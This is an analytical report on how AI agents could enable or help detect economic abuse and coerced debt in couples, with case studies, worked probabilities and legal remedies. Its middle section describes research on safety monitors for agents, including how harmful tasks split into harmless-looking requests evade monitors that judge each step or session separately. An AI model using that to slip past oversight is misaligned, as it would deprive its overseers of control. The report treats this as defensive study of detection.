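An agent would plausibly reduce the effort of abuse, but more for some requests than others. Freezing a card takes seconds in an app, so delegating it saves almost no effort. Monitoring takes much more work, because an abuser has to keep opening the accounts, recognise shop names and remember what his partner said about her day. An agent with read-only access could do most of that from one instruction. Banks' own spending trackers already do some of it, as Bellini points out, so the agent would extend an existing tool.

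The most important change is probably that an agent could watch an account constantly. This is plausible because an agent such as Muse can keep working after its user closes the app. An ordinary alert reports one purchase at a time, and a person has to work out what it means. An agent could compare each purchase with all the earlier ones and report only what seemed unusual. A woman who is putting aside a little money to leave may currently be able to count on her partner getting bored or missing something, but she could not if an agent were watching.

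Whether an agent would make abuse faster is speculative. Speed would make little difference to a single act that is already instant. It could matter if an agent had standing permission to react to events, for example by moving wages as soon as they arrived, because the affected person would have less time to object. But the agent would need control of the account, which several large American banks say they refuse to give outside agents.

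The audit and the clinic records together show that abusers already need very little skill, so the main danger of agents is not that they would let more people use banking controls. An agent might still help an abuser who struggles with long forms or unfamiliar websites, but how much this would matter is speculative.

An agent might also make an abuser seem or feel less responsible. A man could instruct it to keep the household within a budget, leave it to refuse each purchase, and tell his partner that the software decided. Bellini's interviewees said that abusers already present control as help, offering to "handle" the bills. In the Bankwest survey, 30% of people admitted to at least one controlling digital behaviour, and only a third of them had recognised it as abuse at the time. Such people might overlook the harm even more easily if an agent acted for them. This is speculative, since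 none of the three studies tests whether people behave worse when they delegate.

An agent could improve or worsen the record of abuse. A bank's record might show only that a card was frozen using the customer's login. The agent's log might also contain the instruction, perhaps with a reason, which investigators rarely have when a person freezes the card himself. But such a log, like the one Muse keeps, belongs to the user who gave the instruction, and the affected person may not know it exists. Complainants in the *Shortchanged* study already struggled to prove what had happened, and companies often rejected their screenshots. If the decisive evidence were in the abuser's account with an AI company, complainants would have to persuade that company as well.

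### Changes that could help the affected person

An agent working for the affected person could help with some of these problems. Bhattacharya and colleagues propose a "safety checkup" for financial accounts, modelled on an iPhone feature that shows people who can see their data and lets them withdraw access. A customer would be guided through the logins, shared cards and other links to her accounts, with advice on what to do about anything suspicious. An agent with read-only access could plausibly do much of this review and repeat it regularly. It could also organise her records for a complaint, so that she did not have to repeat her whole story to the bank, the credit bureau and the regulator.

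LBC reports that in the 2026 Ipsos survey, 31% of young women and girls who had experienced economic abuse had used digital sources to seek information, help or advice. An agent might explain that a frozen card or a demand for receipts can be part of a pattern of abuse, which could help the many people who would never call their experience financial abuse.

An agent could also pause and ask questions before it acts. The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches AI Scam Intelligence agent* describes an optional assistant from a British bank that does this for suspected fraud. If a customer says he is about to send £3,000 for a new partner's flight, the assistant asks how they met and why the partner cannot pay. It may then suggest that he speak to the bank's staff. An earlier version that checked online marketplace listings raised the rate at which customers cancelled suspicious payments by 300%, though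 the article does not give the starting rate.

That approach works when the person answering is the one at risk and can answer freely. In economic abuse, the person answering may be the abuser, who can lie. A similar question, about whether someone is pressuring her, could still help a woman whose partner has pressed her to make a payment, if she is alone when she reads it. If he is beside her or checks her phone later, the question could put her in more danger, and so could a safety checkup. NNEDV's warning about alerts applies to any agent she uses, because anyone who can open the phone or email account that receives its messages and history can read them.

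## Can abuse be assembled from requests that each look harmless?

An abuser can gain control over someone's money through everyday requests that couples make, and a check that looks at each request alone may pass all of them. Setting up spending alerts or lowering a card limit can be part of a pattern of coercive control, but neither is enough to reveal it. The harm depends on who decided on the change, whether the other person could refuse, and what else has happened in the household.

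Researchers who study AI agents that operate computers face a similar problem. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) points out that single low-level actions often lack the context that would reveal harm. Copying an image is harmless during a backup, but not if the agent does it secretly to steal data. *BraveGuard* (2026), which trains safety monitors for such agents, labels an agent's whole run as safe or unsafe because the safety of one action may depend on the actions before and after it.

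### One household over three months

Daniel and Ruth are an invented couple with a joint account. Daniel uses an AI agent for the household's paperwork. A reviewer, either a person or a monitoring program, later finds four requests in the agent's log.

- In early March, Daniel asks for an alert whenever someone spends from the joint account. The couple went overdrawn in February.
- In late March, he asks for a lower limit on Ruth's card. They are saving for a new boiler.
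- In April, he moves the household bills from the joint account to an account in his own name, which pays cashback on bills.
- In May, he closes a credit card on which Ruth is an additional cardholder. It charges an annual fee and they hardly use it.

Each request has an ordinary reason, and a reviewer who saw only one would have no grounds to object. The same log could also come from two very different households. In one, the couple agreed on all four changes after the overdraft, Ruth gets the same alerts as Daniel, and she can raise her own limit. In the other, Ruth learns of each change when it affects her. By June her card stops working partway through the weekly shop, she has no credit card, she pays her share of the bills into an account she cannot see, and Daniel questions her about what she buys.

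When the reviewer reads the four requests together, they can see that Daniel gave every instruction and that several of the changes leave Ruth with less money, credit or privacy. This is weak evidence of abuse, because in many couples one person does all the paperwork. The log doesn't record whether Ruth agreed to the changes or could undo them, which would help to distinguish care from control. Timing is also a problem, because there is no pattern to find in early March, and by the end of May Daniel has already made all four changes.

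Payment security mostly deals with whether the user approved an action. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that ties each action an agent takes to one exact request the user approved, so that a hijacked agent cannot change the recipient or pay twice. The system does not try to infer the user's intent. Daniel approved all four changes, so this kind of check would not flag them. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that trade and pay, groups threats into agent integrity, transaction authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. It has no category for an authorised user who harms someone in his own household.

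### How much suspicion four requests justify

A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak signs can add up. Suppose that 5% of households like Daniel and Ruth's involve economic abuse. This is the prior, the probability of abuse before the reviewer has read any of the requests. Suppose also that each of the four requests is twice as likely in an abusive household as in any other.

The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 5% means one abusive household for every 19 others, or odds of 1 to 19. Each request doubles the first number, provided that the requests are independent within each group, meaning that a household that makes one request is no more likely to make the rest.

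| Requests the reviewer has read | Odds of abuse | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 2 to 19 | about 10% |
| Two | 4 to 19 | about 17% |
| Three | 8 to 19 | about 30% |
| Four | 16 to 19 | about 46% |

After one such request, abuse is still unlikely, but after four it is nearly as likely as not. If each request were checked without considering the earlier ones, the estimated probability of abuse would never rise above 10%.

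The result depends heavily on the requests being independent, which they probably aren't. A couple who share bills and have just gone overdrawn might make all four requests for the same reason. Suppose each request occurs in 40% of abusive households and 20% of others. If the requests were independent, 256 of every 10,000 abusive households would make all four, against 16 of every 10,000 others, a ratio of 16. But if ordinary budgeting leads 64 of those 10,000 other households to make all four, the ratio falls to 4, the same as for two independent requests. The odds of abuse are then 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

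All four together could also be stronger evidence than the table shows if abusers who do one of these things usually go on to do the rest.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. With a 3% prior, the four requests would raise the probability to between 11% and 33%, depending on whether their joint weight is 4 or 16. With a 15% prior, the range would be 41% to 74%. These priors are close to the official and charity estimates of economic abuse over a year, but the surveys counted people in the general population, not households that use AI agents.

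### How many flags would be wrong

Among 1,000 households with the same prior of 5%, 50 would be abusive and 950 would not. If an automated check catches 80% of the abusive households and wrongly flags 10% of the rest (these rates are also invented), it produces 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, and misses 10 abusive households. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 30%.

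Most of the flags are wrong because harmless households greatly outnumber abusive ones. Catching more abuse would barely improve the check's precision, which would rise only to 34% if it caught all 50 abusive households but still wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise precision to 68%, even if the check still missed 10 abusive households.

The response to a flag therefore matters as much as the flag itself. If the agent refused every request from a flagged household, 95 couples could not do their ordinary budgeting. If the flag was correct, contacting Daniel to ask about Ruth could put her in danger.

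The base rate was much lower at a real bank. Leontjeva, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Abuse in Financial Transaction Descriptions Using Machine Learning*, describe a system at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that looks for abusive messages in the descriptions people attach to payments. They report that fewer than 0.0005% of cases, or five in a million, are abusive in any month. At that rate, out of a million cases, the invented check above would catch four abusive ones and wrongly flag about 100,000 others. The bank instead ranks cases by score and sends the highest to specialists, who review them by hand and decide whether to contact the recipient. For February 2022, the team labelled the 50 highest-scoring cases from each version of its model, and 35 proved to be highly abusive.

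The bank also had to choose between judging single actions and judging patterns. Its team judged each pair of sender and recipient over a month, because one payment gives too little information. A payment marked "I love you" could come from a partner or a harasser, but the same message is much easier to interpret if it arrives every five minutes after the recipient has asked the sender to stop. Judging everything a customer sends would also have hidden the abuse, since an abuser may harass one person and pay many others normally. This is good evidence for looking at relationships, but domestic violence experts could read the bank's messages and decide which relationships were highly abusive, with 87% agreement. A reviewer of Daniel's log would lack that advantage, because a lower card limit contains no message to read.

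No published study appears to have measured the inputs to these calculations for households that use AI agents: how common economic abuse is, how much more often abusers make each request, and how often other couples make all four. Nor does any study appear to have measured how much of this abuse a check would catch or how many harmless households it would flag. An agent's provider could count how often users make the four requests together, but it could not tell which of those users were abusive without evidence from the people affected.

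### Tests of monitors that read whole sequences

Research on judging sequences has grown quickly since 2025, though most of it concerns cyberattacks, fraud or accidents. These studies usually test a monitor, a second system that reads what the agent is doing and flags anything harmful.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 synthetic records of agents at work for *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Some contain a harmful task that the user has divided into harmless-looking requests. When each monitor could flag up to 10% of the harmless records, the same false-alarm rate as in the household calculation, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the divided tasks. A monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78%, while one given the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

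Context clearly helped, but the monitor did surprisingly well without it, probably because many of these tasks include at least one openly harmful act. In one case, the agent harvests passwords and emails them to an attacker. Daniel's log contains nothing like that, so a monitor would probably do worse at detecting economic abuse than it did on these tasks.

The monitors were much worse at flagging at the right moment. Pramod and colleagues defined a window that runs from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the harmful goal. The monitors' first flag fell inside this window for only 14% to 50% of the divided tasks, mostly because they flagged too early. In the household example, flagging too early would mean treating Daniel as an abuser because he had asked for spending alerts. The monitor that had caught 96% placed its first flag inside the window for 17%. This rose to 43%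 when the researchers told it to judge the agent's actions rather than the conversation's topic.

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI models as monitors on 1,139 sequences of actions and found the same tendency. The best model stopped the agent at the right moment and named the risk correctly in 40.7% of cases. On average, the models stopped the agent too early in 46.6% of cases and too late in fewer than 1%. Smaller models often reacted to words such as "payment" and "transfer" when nothing was wrong, and those words come up constantly when an agent manages household money. Some larger models waited for a real warning sign, such as a name that didn't match the payment.

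These results may understate what current systems can do, because the models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, are older than today's leading ones. But every sequence in the benchmark leads to a hazard, so the study does not measure how often a monitor would interrupt a household where nothing is wrong.

*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) is the closest work on harm between people. It studies agents that help a user deceive, isolate or pressure someone else, and notes that storing details of a person's vulnerabilities, drafting follow-up messages and scheduling contact can each look like ordinary help but together amount to manipulation. The researchers' filter, which replaced manipulative replies with a refusal, cut the share of harmful replies from 15% to zero in 40 staged conversations. In half of those conversations, the user was seeking help against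 manipulation.

That zero is weaker evidence than it seems because the same AI judge decided which replies to block and then scored the results, so it was likely to find no harmful replies among those that remained. A second judge also found no harmful replies after filtering, but on a separate set of single requests. The agent ran on a small model, and in the main tests the filter had information identifying the manipulators. Without that information, it blocked the reply to someone who had asked whether a chat partner's words were manipulative.

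The human check is the more worrying result for detecting economic abuse. Three people rated 60 of the replies and agreed only moderately on which were harmful, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They could read the request and the reply in full, while someone reviewing card limits and bill payments would have far less information.

### What an agent would need to see the pattern

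To detect abuse spread across several requests, an agent would need to remember the earlier ones. Daniel made his requests over three months, so an agent that starts afresh in each session would process each one without the others. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a monitor that judges each session separately with one that reads the complete log of every session. Both caught only about half as many attacks when the evidence was visible only across sessions, so keeping a complete log was not enough. A monitor that kept only the 50 most telling fragments did best, perhaps because it had less irrelevant material to read. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and one family of AI models, and its author works for a company, Intrinsec AI.

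Azarafrooz also gave every agent in the test a written job description with firm prohibitions, such as never sharing credentials, because a monitor needs rules to detect violations. There is no comparable rulebook for how a couple should divide their money.

A monitor's memory can also extend across users. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for cyberattacks that groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model read a group once it looks suspicious enough. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% with 2.7% false alarms. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both with about 1.5% false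 alarms. This is a useful improvement, but the method relies on the parts of an attack resembling each other, and a spending alert and a closed credit card have little in common except that both affect Ruth.

Keeping a history of requests creates a privacy risk. *ProjGuard* (2026), another monitor for agents that use computers, warns that the histories it reads may contain sensitive information. In this household, the history would include months of Ruth's purchases, though she never agreed to let the agent keep them. If Daniel can open it, he gains a better record of her spending than the bank's app gives him, and he might also find a note that the agent suspects him. Old suspicions can also mislead the agent. Brown and colleagues found in testing that ambiguous examples stayed in an earlier version's memory too long and caused many false alarms. Shorter records would reduce some of these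 risks. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* tried a method from Anthropic that summarises each interaction and combines the summaries into a report on overall use. A summary exposes less but may omit an important detail, such as whose card Daniel limited.

An agent would also need information about who owns what. It may have only a card number and a limit, and no sign that Ruth carries the card or that her wages go into the joint account. Her bank would have much of this information, but AP2's payment mandates have no field for it. To supply it, the agent's provider would have to keep a record of who lives with whom, who earns what and which accounts each person can use. Ruth may have no contract with the provider and no easy way to correct this record, which could also be out of date when it matters most, for example if she has moved out and Daniel's agent still treats her as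 part of the household.

Finally, an agent would need to see what happens on other services. Daniel could set the alerts through his agent, lower the limit in the banking app, and deal with the energy supplier and credit card company by phone. The agent would then see only one of the four requests, and by the invented numbers above, the probability of abuse would stay at about 10%. The bank might see two or three of the changes but not Daniel's conversations with the agent.

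Joining these records would show more of the pattern, but it would intrude on privacy the most of the three options. Companies would have to share details of people's spending, debts and relationships, mostly about couples who have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn against treating high detection scores as proof that monitors are ready for real users. If companies shared suspicions as well as records, one company's mistaken flag could reach a couple's lender. A correct flag could expose Ruth if Daniel asked any of the companies for a copy of his data and the reply revealed the flag.

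## What happens when debt is taken out in another person's name?

A credit application names the person who will have to repay the money, whereas a spending alert or a lower card limit may not name anyone. If Daniel told an agent to apply for a loan in Ruth's name, the agent could see a warning sign in that request alone, without needing three months of history. There would be no such sign if Ruth applied herself because she was afraid of Daniel, which research suggests is more common.

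### Fraud and coerced signatures

The term "coerced debt" comes from *Coerced Debt* (2012) by Angela Littwin, a law professor at the University of Texas. She defined it as non-consensual credit transactions in an intimate relationship where one partner uses coercive control to dominate the other. She interviewed 55 professionals who worked with survivors of domestic violence, and 51 had come across coerced debt. Other relatives also take out debt in a person's name. In *Disregarded and in Debt* (2025), a report by Bopp Stark and Sanchez-Adams for the National Consumer Law Center in the United States, an advocate in Vermont described parents who take out credit cards in their babies' names.

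An abuser can create the debt in two main ways. In a fraudulent transaction, he borrows in his partner's name without her knowledge or consent, for example by using her details to get a car loan. In a coercive transaction, she borrows or buys on credit herself because she fears what he will do if she refuses. A woman who discovers a fraudulent debt may also be too afraid to report it.

### What the studies found

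In 2020, Littwin, Adrienne Adams and McKenzie Javorka published a survey of survivors themselves. For eight weeks in 2014, staff at the US National Domestic Violence Hotline invited women who were not in crisis to answer questions at the end of their call, and the study used 1,823 responses. Michigan State University reports that 52% of the women had experienced coerced debt, 43% through coercive transactions and 22% through fraudulent ones.

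The researchers counted a transaction as coercive if a partner had convinced or pressured the woman to borrow against her wishes and she had expected something bad to happen if she refused. Of the women who named a consequence, 38% feared physical harm and 66% feared psychological harm, which included being screamed at or left. The 43% therefore includes both women who thought they might be killed and women who expected an argument. An argument may be frightening enough in a violent relationship, but a lender would probably find it less convincing evidence of coercion.

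About a quarter of eligible callers took part, and all had sought help, so the survey does not show how common coerced debt is among women generally. Of the participants who explained how they found out about a fraudulent debt, 62% had heard from a creditor or debt collector.

For *Describing Coerced Debt Created in Abusive Marriages*, Adams, Littwin and colleagues (2025) used divorce records from one large county in the American South to recruit 187 women who had recently divorced a controlling husband. Interviewers reviewed each woman's credit report with her, covering 2,833 accounts. They found coerced debt in 116 cases, with an average of 4.4 debts per woman and a median total of $22,000.

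Of these 116 women, 81% had debts from coercion and 60% had debts from fraud. Another 26% had debts from what the researchers call manipulation, where the husband lied or tricked his wife into agreeing but did not threaten her. The balance between coercion and fraud varied with the type of credit. (An account can appear in both columns.)

| Type of credit | Accounts with coercion | Accounts with fraud |
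|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 176 | 116 |
| Vehicle loans | 36 | 14 |
| Personal loans | 42 | 6 |
| Mortgages | 30 | 4 |
| Student loans | 55 | 0 |

Fraud was fairly common on credit cards, which a husband can use once he has the card or its number. It was rare for mortgages, perhaps because the lender deals with the borrower more closely and an abuser needs her to take part. If so, stricter identity checks might prevent some fraud but lead some abusers to demand her signature instead. The figures for student loans are less reliable because nine women account for all 55 coerced loans. Most of the women had degrees, and the researchers chose women whose husbands had controlled them, so the results do not apply to all divorces.

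Scottish Women's Aid's *It's always there, like a shadow behind you* (2026) draws on the experiences of 86 survivors and advocacy workers across Scotland. They described debts from loans and credit cards, as well as council tax, rent, energy arrears and debts to the benefits system. Many of these debts build up without a credit application, so better checks by lenders would not prevent them. Some women's debts kept growing after they had left, through joint accounts and unpaid bills.

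The Scottish Illegal Money Lending Unit, which investigates loan sharks, co-commissioned the research. The study found that a small number of women had turned to illegal lenders when they had no other way to cope. It called this number "small but significant", according to a Sky News report carried by Manx Radio. Others went without essentials, sold possessions or returned to the abuser. The study is qualitative, so it cannot show how common these outcomes are, but it suggests that coerced debt from an ordinary lender can push someone towards a more dangerous one.

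### A credit application, stage by stage

Most online lenders identify the applicant, assess whether she can afford the loan, obtain her consent, pay out the money and send notices. No published study appears to have tested what happens when an AI agent applies for a loan on behalf of someone other than the named borrower, so the likely effects have to be inferred from how abusers get through these stages now.

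The lender checks identity by comparing the details on the form with a credit file, and may also ask for a document, a photograph or a code sent to a phone. As with a banking app, a husband can often get past these checks. An agent could make him harder to spot, because a form completed by software will look normal once honest borrowers use agents too. The lender should ask whom the agent is acting for and stop the application if it is not the named borrower, unless the user has legal authority to act for her. The agent's provider could apply the same rule before the agent submits anything. Neither check would work if the husband had signed in to the agent as his wife, so the lender would also need to check the borrower herself, for example by matching a live picture to her identity document.

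The affordability check is unlikely to help, because it tests whether the named borrower can repay, and an agent with access to her accounts could supply accurate figures. Abusers often choose their partner's name because she will pass the check. In the divorce study, the most common reason husbands gave for using their wives' names was that they lacked the credit rating or income to borrow themselves. An agent could easily submit a run of applications in one person's name, but a lender could watch for this and have an employee speak to her before lending.

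Borrowers usually consent by ticking a box or signing on a screen. If an agent does this, it shows the lender what the agent's user wanted, which may not be what the borrower wanted. Lenders should reserve this step for the named borrower, much as AP2 prevents the AI model from approving a purchase. That would stop a loan that Ruth knew nothing about, but not one she signed with Daniel beside her. For a large loan, an employee could speak to her alone and let her withdraw. The lender could then record the refusal as an ordinary lending decision, which would not reveal what she had said.

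An agent could have the loan paid into its user's account, and the lender should catch this by paying only into an account in the borrower's name. A joint account would pass that check even if the borrower could not use it. Bopp Stark and Sanchez-Adams describe a Texas woman whose husband made her have her wages paid into a joint account. He lent her the debit card for a limited time and purpose, then took it back. Wells Fargo, an American bank, insisted that she must have benefited from a credit card linked to the account because her name was on both.

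Finally, the lender sends the agreement, statements and reminders. If they reach the borrower, these are her best chance of discovering a fraud, as the hotline survey found. One survivor of elder abuse in California received no statements for years because the abuser had them sent to the abuser's own email address. When she obtained copies, the creditor told her she had missed the deadline to dispute the charges. An agent that fills in the application would also fill in the contact details, so lenders should send the first notice to an address or number that they can confirm was the borrower's before the application, although an abuser who shares her home may still intercept a letter.

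### Buy-now-pay-later and overdrafts

Buy-now-pay-later lets a shopper split a purchase into instalments, and it fits most of these stages into a checkout page. If the affected person already has an account with the provider, an agent using her login might not need to make a new application. The best time to intervene is when the agent chooses how to pay. It could treat instalments as borrowing and wait for the person who will owe the money to confirm on her own device. American providers may feel little pressure to add this step. PYMNTS's *CFPB Drops High-Profile Cases and Signals a Narrower Agenda* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator whose complaints *Shortchanged* analysed, has made enforcement against these firms a lower priority.

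An overdraft may let someone borrow without applying each time. If an agent pays bills from a joint account and takes the balance below zero, both holders may owe the bank, even if one of them never saw the payments. The bank checked their identity and consent when they arranged the overdraft, which may have been years earlier. An agent should therefore not overdraw the account unless both holders have agreed that it can borrow. If someone asks for a higher overdraft limit, the bank should treat the request as new credit and confirm it with each holder. A bank can do this more easily than most lenders because it already knows who the holders are.

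### Blocking a debt on an American credit report

The main federal remedy in the United States is a block under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs the files that credit bureaus keep on borrowers. The block removes the debt from the victim's credit report but does not cancel it, as Hulse (2025) points out, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group. Bopp Stark and Sanchez-Adams explain the process.

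1. The victim writes to each credit bureau to identify the fraudulent debt and request a block. She encloses proof of identity and an identity theft report.
2. The report must be one that she has filed with a law enforcement agency, and she must face criminal penalties if it is false.
3. The bureau or the lender has 15 days to ask her for more information.
4. Once the bureau accepts the report, it has four business days to block the debt, and it must notify the lender.

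Many survivors have trouble getting a police report. A police officer in California told one woman that a spouse "cannot steal your identity". In El Paso, Texas, an officer contacted a survivor's abuser even after she had said she feared for her own safety and her daughter's. The Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, offers its own identity theft report, but advocates say that credit bureaus often refuse to accept it without a police report.

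A bureau can also refuse a block if the victim obtained goods, services or money from the transaction. This makes sense for fraud by a stranger, because someone who kept the goods was probably not a victim. It works badly when the victim and the abuser share a home, because lenders can argue that she benefited from whatever the household bought. In the divorce study, 72% of the women with coerced debt said that some of it had paid for necessities such as groceries, rent or furniture. A woman may have benefited from these purchases without agreeing to the loan.

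*Disregarded and in Debt* reports a January and February 2025 survey of more than 200 lawyers, advocates and others who help survivors. Some 70% said that none of the survivors they worked with had ever obtained a block. For ordinary credit report disputes, 97% chose answers ranging from "no one, ever" to "a few" for how many survivors had succeeded. These are respondents' impressions, not success rates. "A few" could be anywhere from hardly any to most of an advocate's clients, and the next option up was "many or most". The survey also went out through advocacy networks to gather evidence for a rule change. Even so, the result for blocks would be hard to explain if the process worked reasonably well.

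### Why a coerced signature is harder to undo

The FCRA defines identity theft as "a fraud committed using the identifying information of another person". If Daniel borrows in Ruth's name, he has used her information. But if he threatens her until she signs for the loan herself, she has used her own information, and Hulse argues that this is not identity theft.

Coerced debt is also hard to dispute in practice. A lender investigating fraud can ask whether the named borrower made the application, and check the signature, phone and address. A coerced borrower did make the application, so each check counts against her. When a survivor in Michigan disputed her debts as coerced, the creditors replied that she had authorised them. The remedy is therefore weakest for coercive transactions, which both American studies found to be more common.

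Lenders sometimes treat a partner's fraud as consent. A woman in California called her bank about an unexpectedly high card balance and wondered aloud whether her boyfriend had used the card. The employee did not open a dispute, and the bank's lawyers later cited the call as evidence that she had accepted responsibility.

In simple cases, using an agent does not change whether a debt is fraudulent or coerced. If a man has an agent apply for credit in his wife's name without telling her, he has committed fraud, just as if he had filled in the form himself. If she signs under threat, her signature is coerced whether a person or an agent prepared the paperwork.

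The difficult case lies between these two. Suppose a man pressures his partner into giving an agent broad permission to manage her finances, and weeks later he has it take out a loan that she never sees. She was coerced when she gave the permission, but she did not know about the loan. A lender might say that she authorised the agent and so authorised the debt. She could reply that nobody asked her about this loan, which makes it more like fraud than a coerced signature. The FCRA's definition does not settle the question, and the answer may depend on how widely she worded the permission. If lenders accepted a general permission as consent to borrow, one moment of pressure could bind her to many debts. A rule that she must approve each new loan herself would keep such cases closer to fraud, where she has a better chance of relief. (The agent's log might help to prove what happened, which a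 later section takes up.)

### State laws and the stalled federal rule

Several American states have passed laws that cover coercion as well as fraud, but their protections differ. Under the Illinois law of August 2025, "a debtor is not liable for any coerced debt" (quoted in Orrick, *Illinois enacts law limiting liability for coerced debt*, 2025). This goes further than a credit-report block, which leaves the debt in place. To claim this protection, the borrower sends the debt collector a statement with supporting evidence, such as a police report, a court order or verification from a qualified third party. In Delaware, a court can declare that a debt resulted from abuse, which gives the survivor strong evidence for a credit-report dispute.

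The version of New York's coerced debt law that the governor signed in December 2025 required a creditor to stop collecting once the borrower supplied a sworn statement and documents. The creditor then had ten business days to tell the credit bureaus about the dispute and 30 business days to finish its review, according to Orrick's *New York State enacts rights of action for coerced debt claims* (2026). When the governor signed the law, she complained of "technical errors, substantive issues and structural defects", according to Quinn and Dodge's *New York Amends, Delays Coerced Debt Law* (2026). An amendment in March 2026 removed the law's reliance on the concept of "economic abuse", which National Law Review's *New York Revised Coerced Debt Protections* (2026) describes as narrowing its scope. The new effective date is 17 June 2026, according to Cullen and Dykman's *New York Amends Recently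 Enacted Law Prohibiting the Collection of Coerced Debt* (2026).

It is too early to know how well most of these laws work. Maine's law dates from 2019, and an advocate there said survivors had been more successful since it passed, though "not to a sufficient level". The advocate thought credit bureaus were still assessing the claims as ordinary identity theft. California's law does not apply to older debts.

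Divorce courts are not a reliable alternative. A survivor in Alaska said her former husband was supposed to refinance the mortgage on the house he received in their divorce, but he stopped paying it and her credit score fell from the 800s to the 500s. Littwin, Adams and Angie Kennedy studied divorce and debt law together and described the result in their paper's title as "ineffective relief." Public Citizen's *Study of the effectiveness of legal remedies for coerced debt* reproduces the title and abstract.

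A federal rule could extend the credit-report block nationwide to debts that victims were coerced into signing for. In August 2024, the National Consumer Law Center and the Center for Survivor Agency and Justice asked the CFPB to add the words "without effective consent" to its definition of identity theft. They also asked it to stop credit bureaus from refusing to block coerced debts on the grounds that the victim had supposedly benefited. In December 2024, the CFPB published an advance notice, which regulators use to gather information before proposing a rule, and it took comments until March 2025.

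The CFPB has not proposed a rule since. Mondaq's *CFPB Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda* reports that the plan was still at an early stage in the agency's spring 2025 agenda. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the next agenda, which came out in mid-2026 but reflects the position in January, lists it as a "long-term action" with no deadline. The CFPB uses that label for action it expects more than a year away. It has not formally dropped the plan, but survivors cannot count on it.

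### Would people make false claims?

Lenders worry that people would claim coercion to escape debts they had willingly taken on, a risk Hulse calls "credit washing". He argues that if borrowers could simply attest to coercion, credit reports would become less accurate and lenders would judge risk badly. He also expects lenders to decide similar cases differently, because they would have to make subjective judgements about relationships. America's Credit Unions' *Comments needed on CFPB coerced debt proposal* (2025) raises a related concern about the cost and risk of investigating such claims.

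These concerns are reasonable, since a lender's records rarely show whether a borrower was afraid, but a law on coerced debt can require more evidence than the borrower's word. Someone who lies in an identity theft report can already be prosecuted, and a credit bureau can lift a block obtained with false information. New York's law as first enacted required a sworn statement and independent support, which could be a court order, a police report or a notarised statement from a professional such as a social worker or doctor, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York Enacts Coerced Debt Law Protecting Survivors of Economic Abuse* (2025).

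Stricter evidence requirements would deter some false claims but exclude some real victims. In the 2025 survey, 83% of respondents said that survivors were at least sometimes afraid to get a police report. Accepting statements from professionals is probably the better compromise, because a survivor can get one without alerting the police or the abuser, but this still excludes survivors who have told nobody. Neither side gives a rate of false coercion claims, so it is unclear how much protection lenders need.

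Hulse also objects on legal grounds, arguing that only Congress can extend identity theft to coerced debt. But the sentence he quotes from the FCRA also lets the CFPB define the term further by regulation, and the agency's preliminary view was that it had the authority to do so. A court could fairly ask whether "further definition" can cover a person who used her own name. Congress or a state legislature could avoid that question by giving coerced debt its own procedure, as several states have done.

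### Relief in the UK

In the UK, a survivor depends largely on persuading each creditor. The Economic Abuse Evidence Form, which Surviving Economic Abuse developed with the charity Money Advice Plus, is meant to make this easier. A debt adviser completes the form and sends it to the survivor's creditors, so she does not have to tell her story to each one. The form can support a claim about a coerced signature as well as fraud, because the adviser describes the abuse and its effect on the survivor's finances. It does not oblige a creditor to write off the debt.

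Even if a creditor writes off the debt, the missed payments may stay on the victim's credit file. A default normally remains for six years. She can add a short note to explain it, but this does not remove it. *Have you been a victim of coerced debt*, a YourMoney article about a report by the debt charity StepChange, describes survivors who spend years repaying, have trouble getting financial services and sometimes cannot work in certain jobs. StepChange wants the government to set up a task force on the problem.

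Scottish Women's Aid proposes a relief scheme that could pause, reduce or write off debts to devolved public bodies, such as council tax and rent arrears, if they resulted from domestic abuse. The scheme would help with debts that survivors in the Scottish study said were among the most harshly collected, but it would not cover bank loans or credit cards.

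## Does legal access to a joint account make a request legitimate?

Legal access to a joint account does not by itself make a request legitimate. A lender can require Ruth's own approval for a loan in her name, but on most joint accounts Daniel can move money without asking her. If he tells an agent to empty their account, the bank would probably let him do the same thing himself. But the bank's rules determine only whether the transfer can go through, not whose money it is or whether Ruth agreed.

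### Access, permission, ownership and agreement

Access means being able to get into an account with a login, passcode, card or unlocked phone. Permission means what the bank's terms allow a person to do with the account. Ownership concerns whose money it legally is, and agreement concerns whether the other account holder has freely accepted this particular action.

A person can have the bank's permission to withdraw money, own the money, or be able to reach it in practice, without having the other two. *Survivors' Needs* (Royal, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 women for Surviving Economic Abuse, some of whom described abusers who kept them out of joint accounts. The bank would have let these women withdraw money, and some of it was probably theirs, but they could not reach it. The means test for legal aid still counts joint accounts, so a woman may appear to have money for a lawyer when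 she cannot use it.

| Account or card | Access | The bank's permission | Ownership | The other person's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint account, either holder can act alone | Each holder | Either can usually withdraw everything | Depends on local law and the evidence | The bank does not ask for it |
| Joint account, both must sign | Each holder | Both must approve a withdrawal | Depends on local law and the evidence | Both approve, though one may be under pressure |
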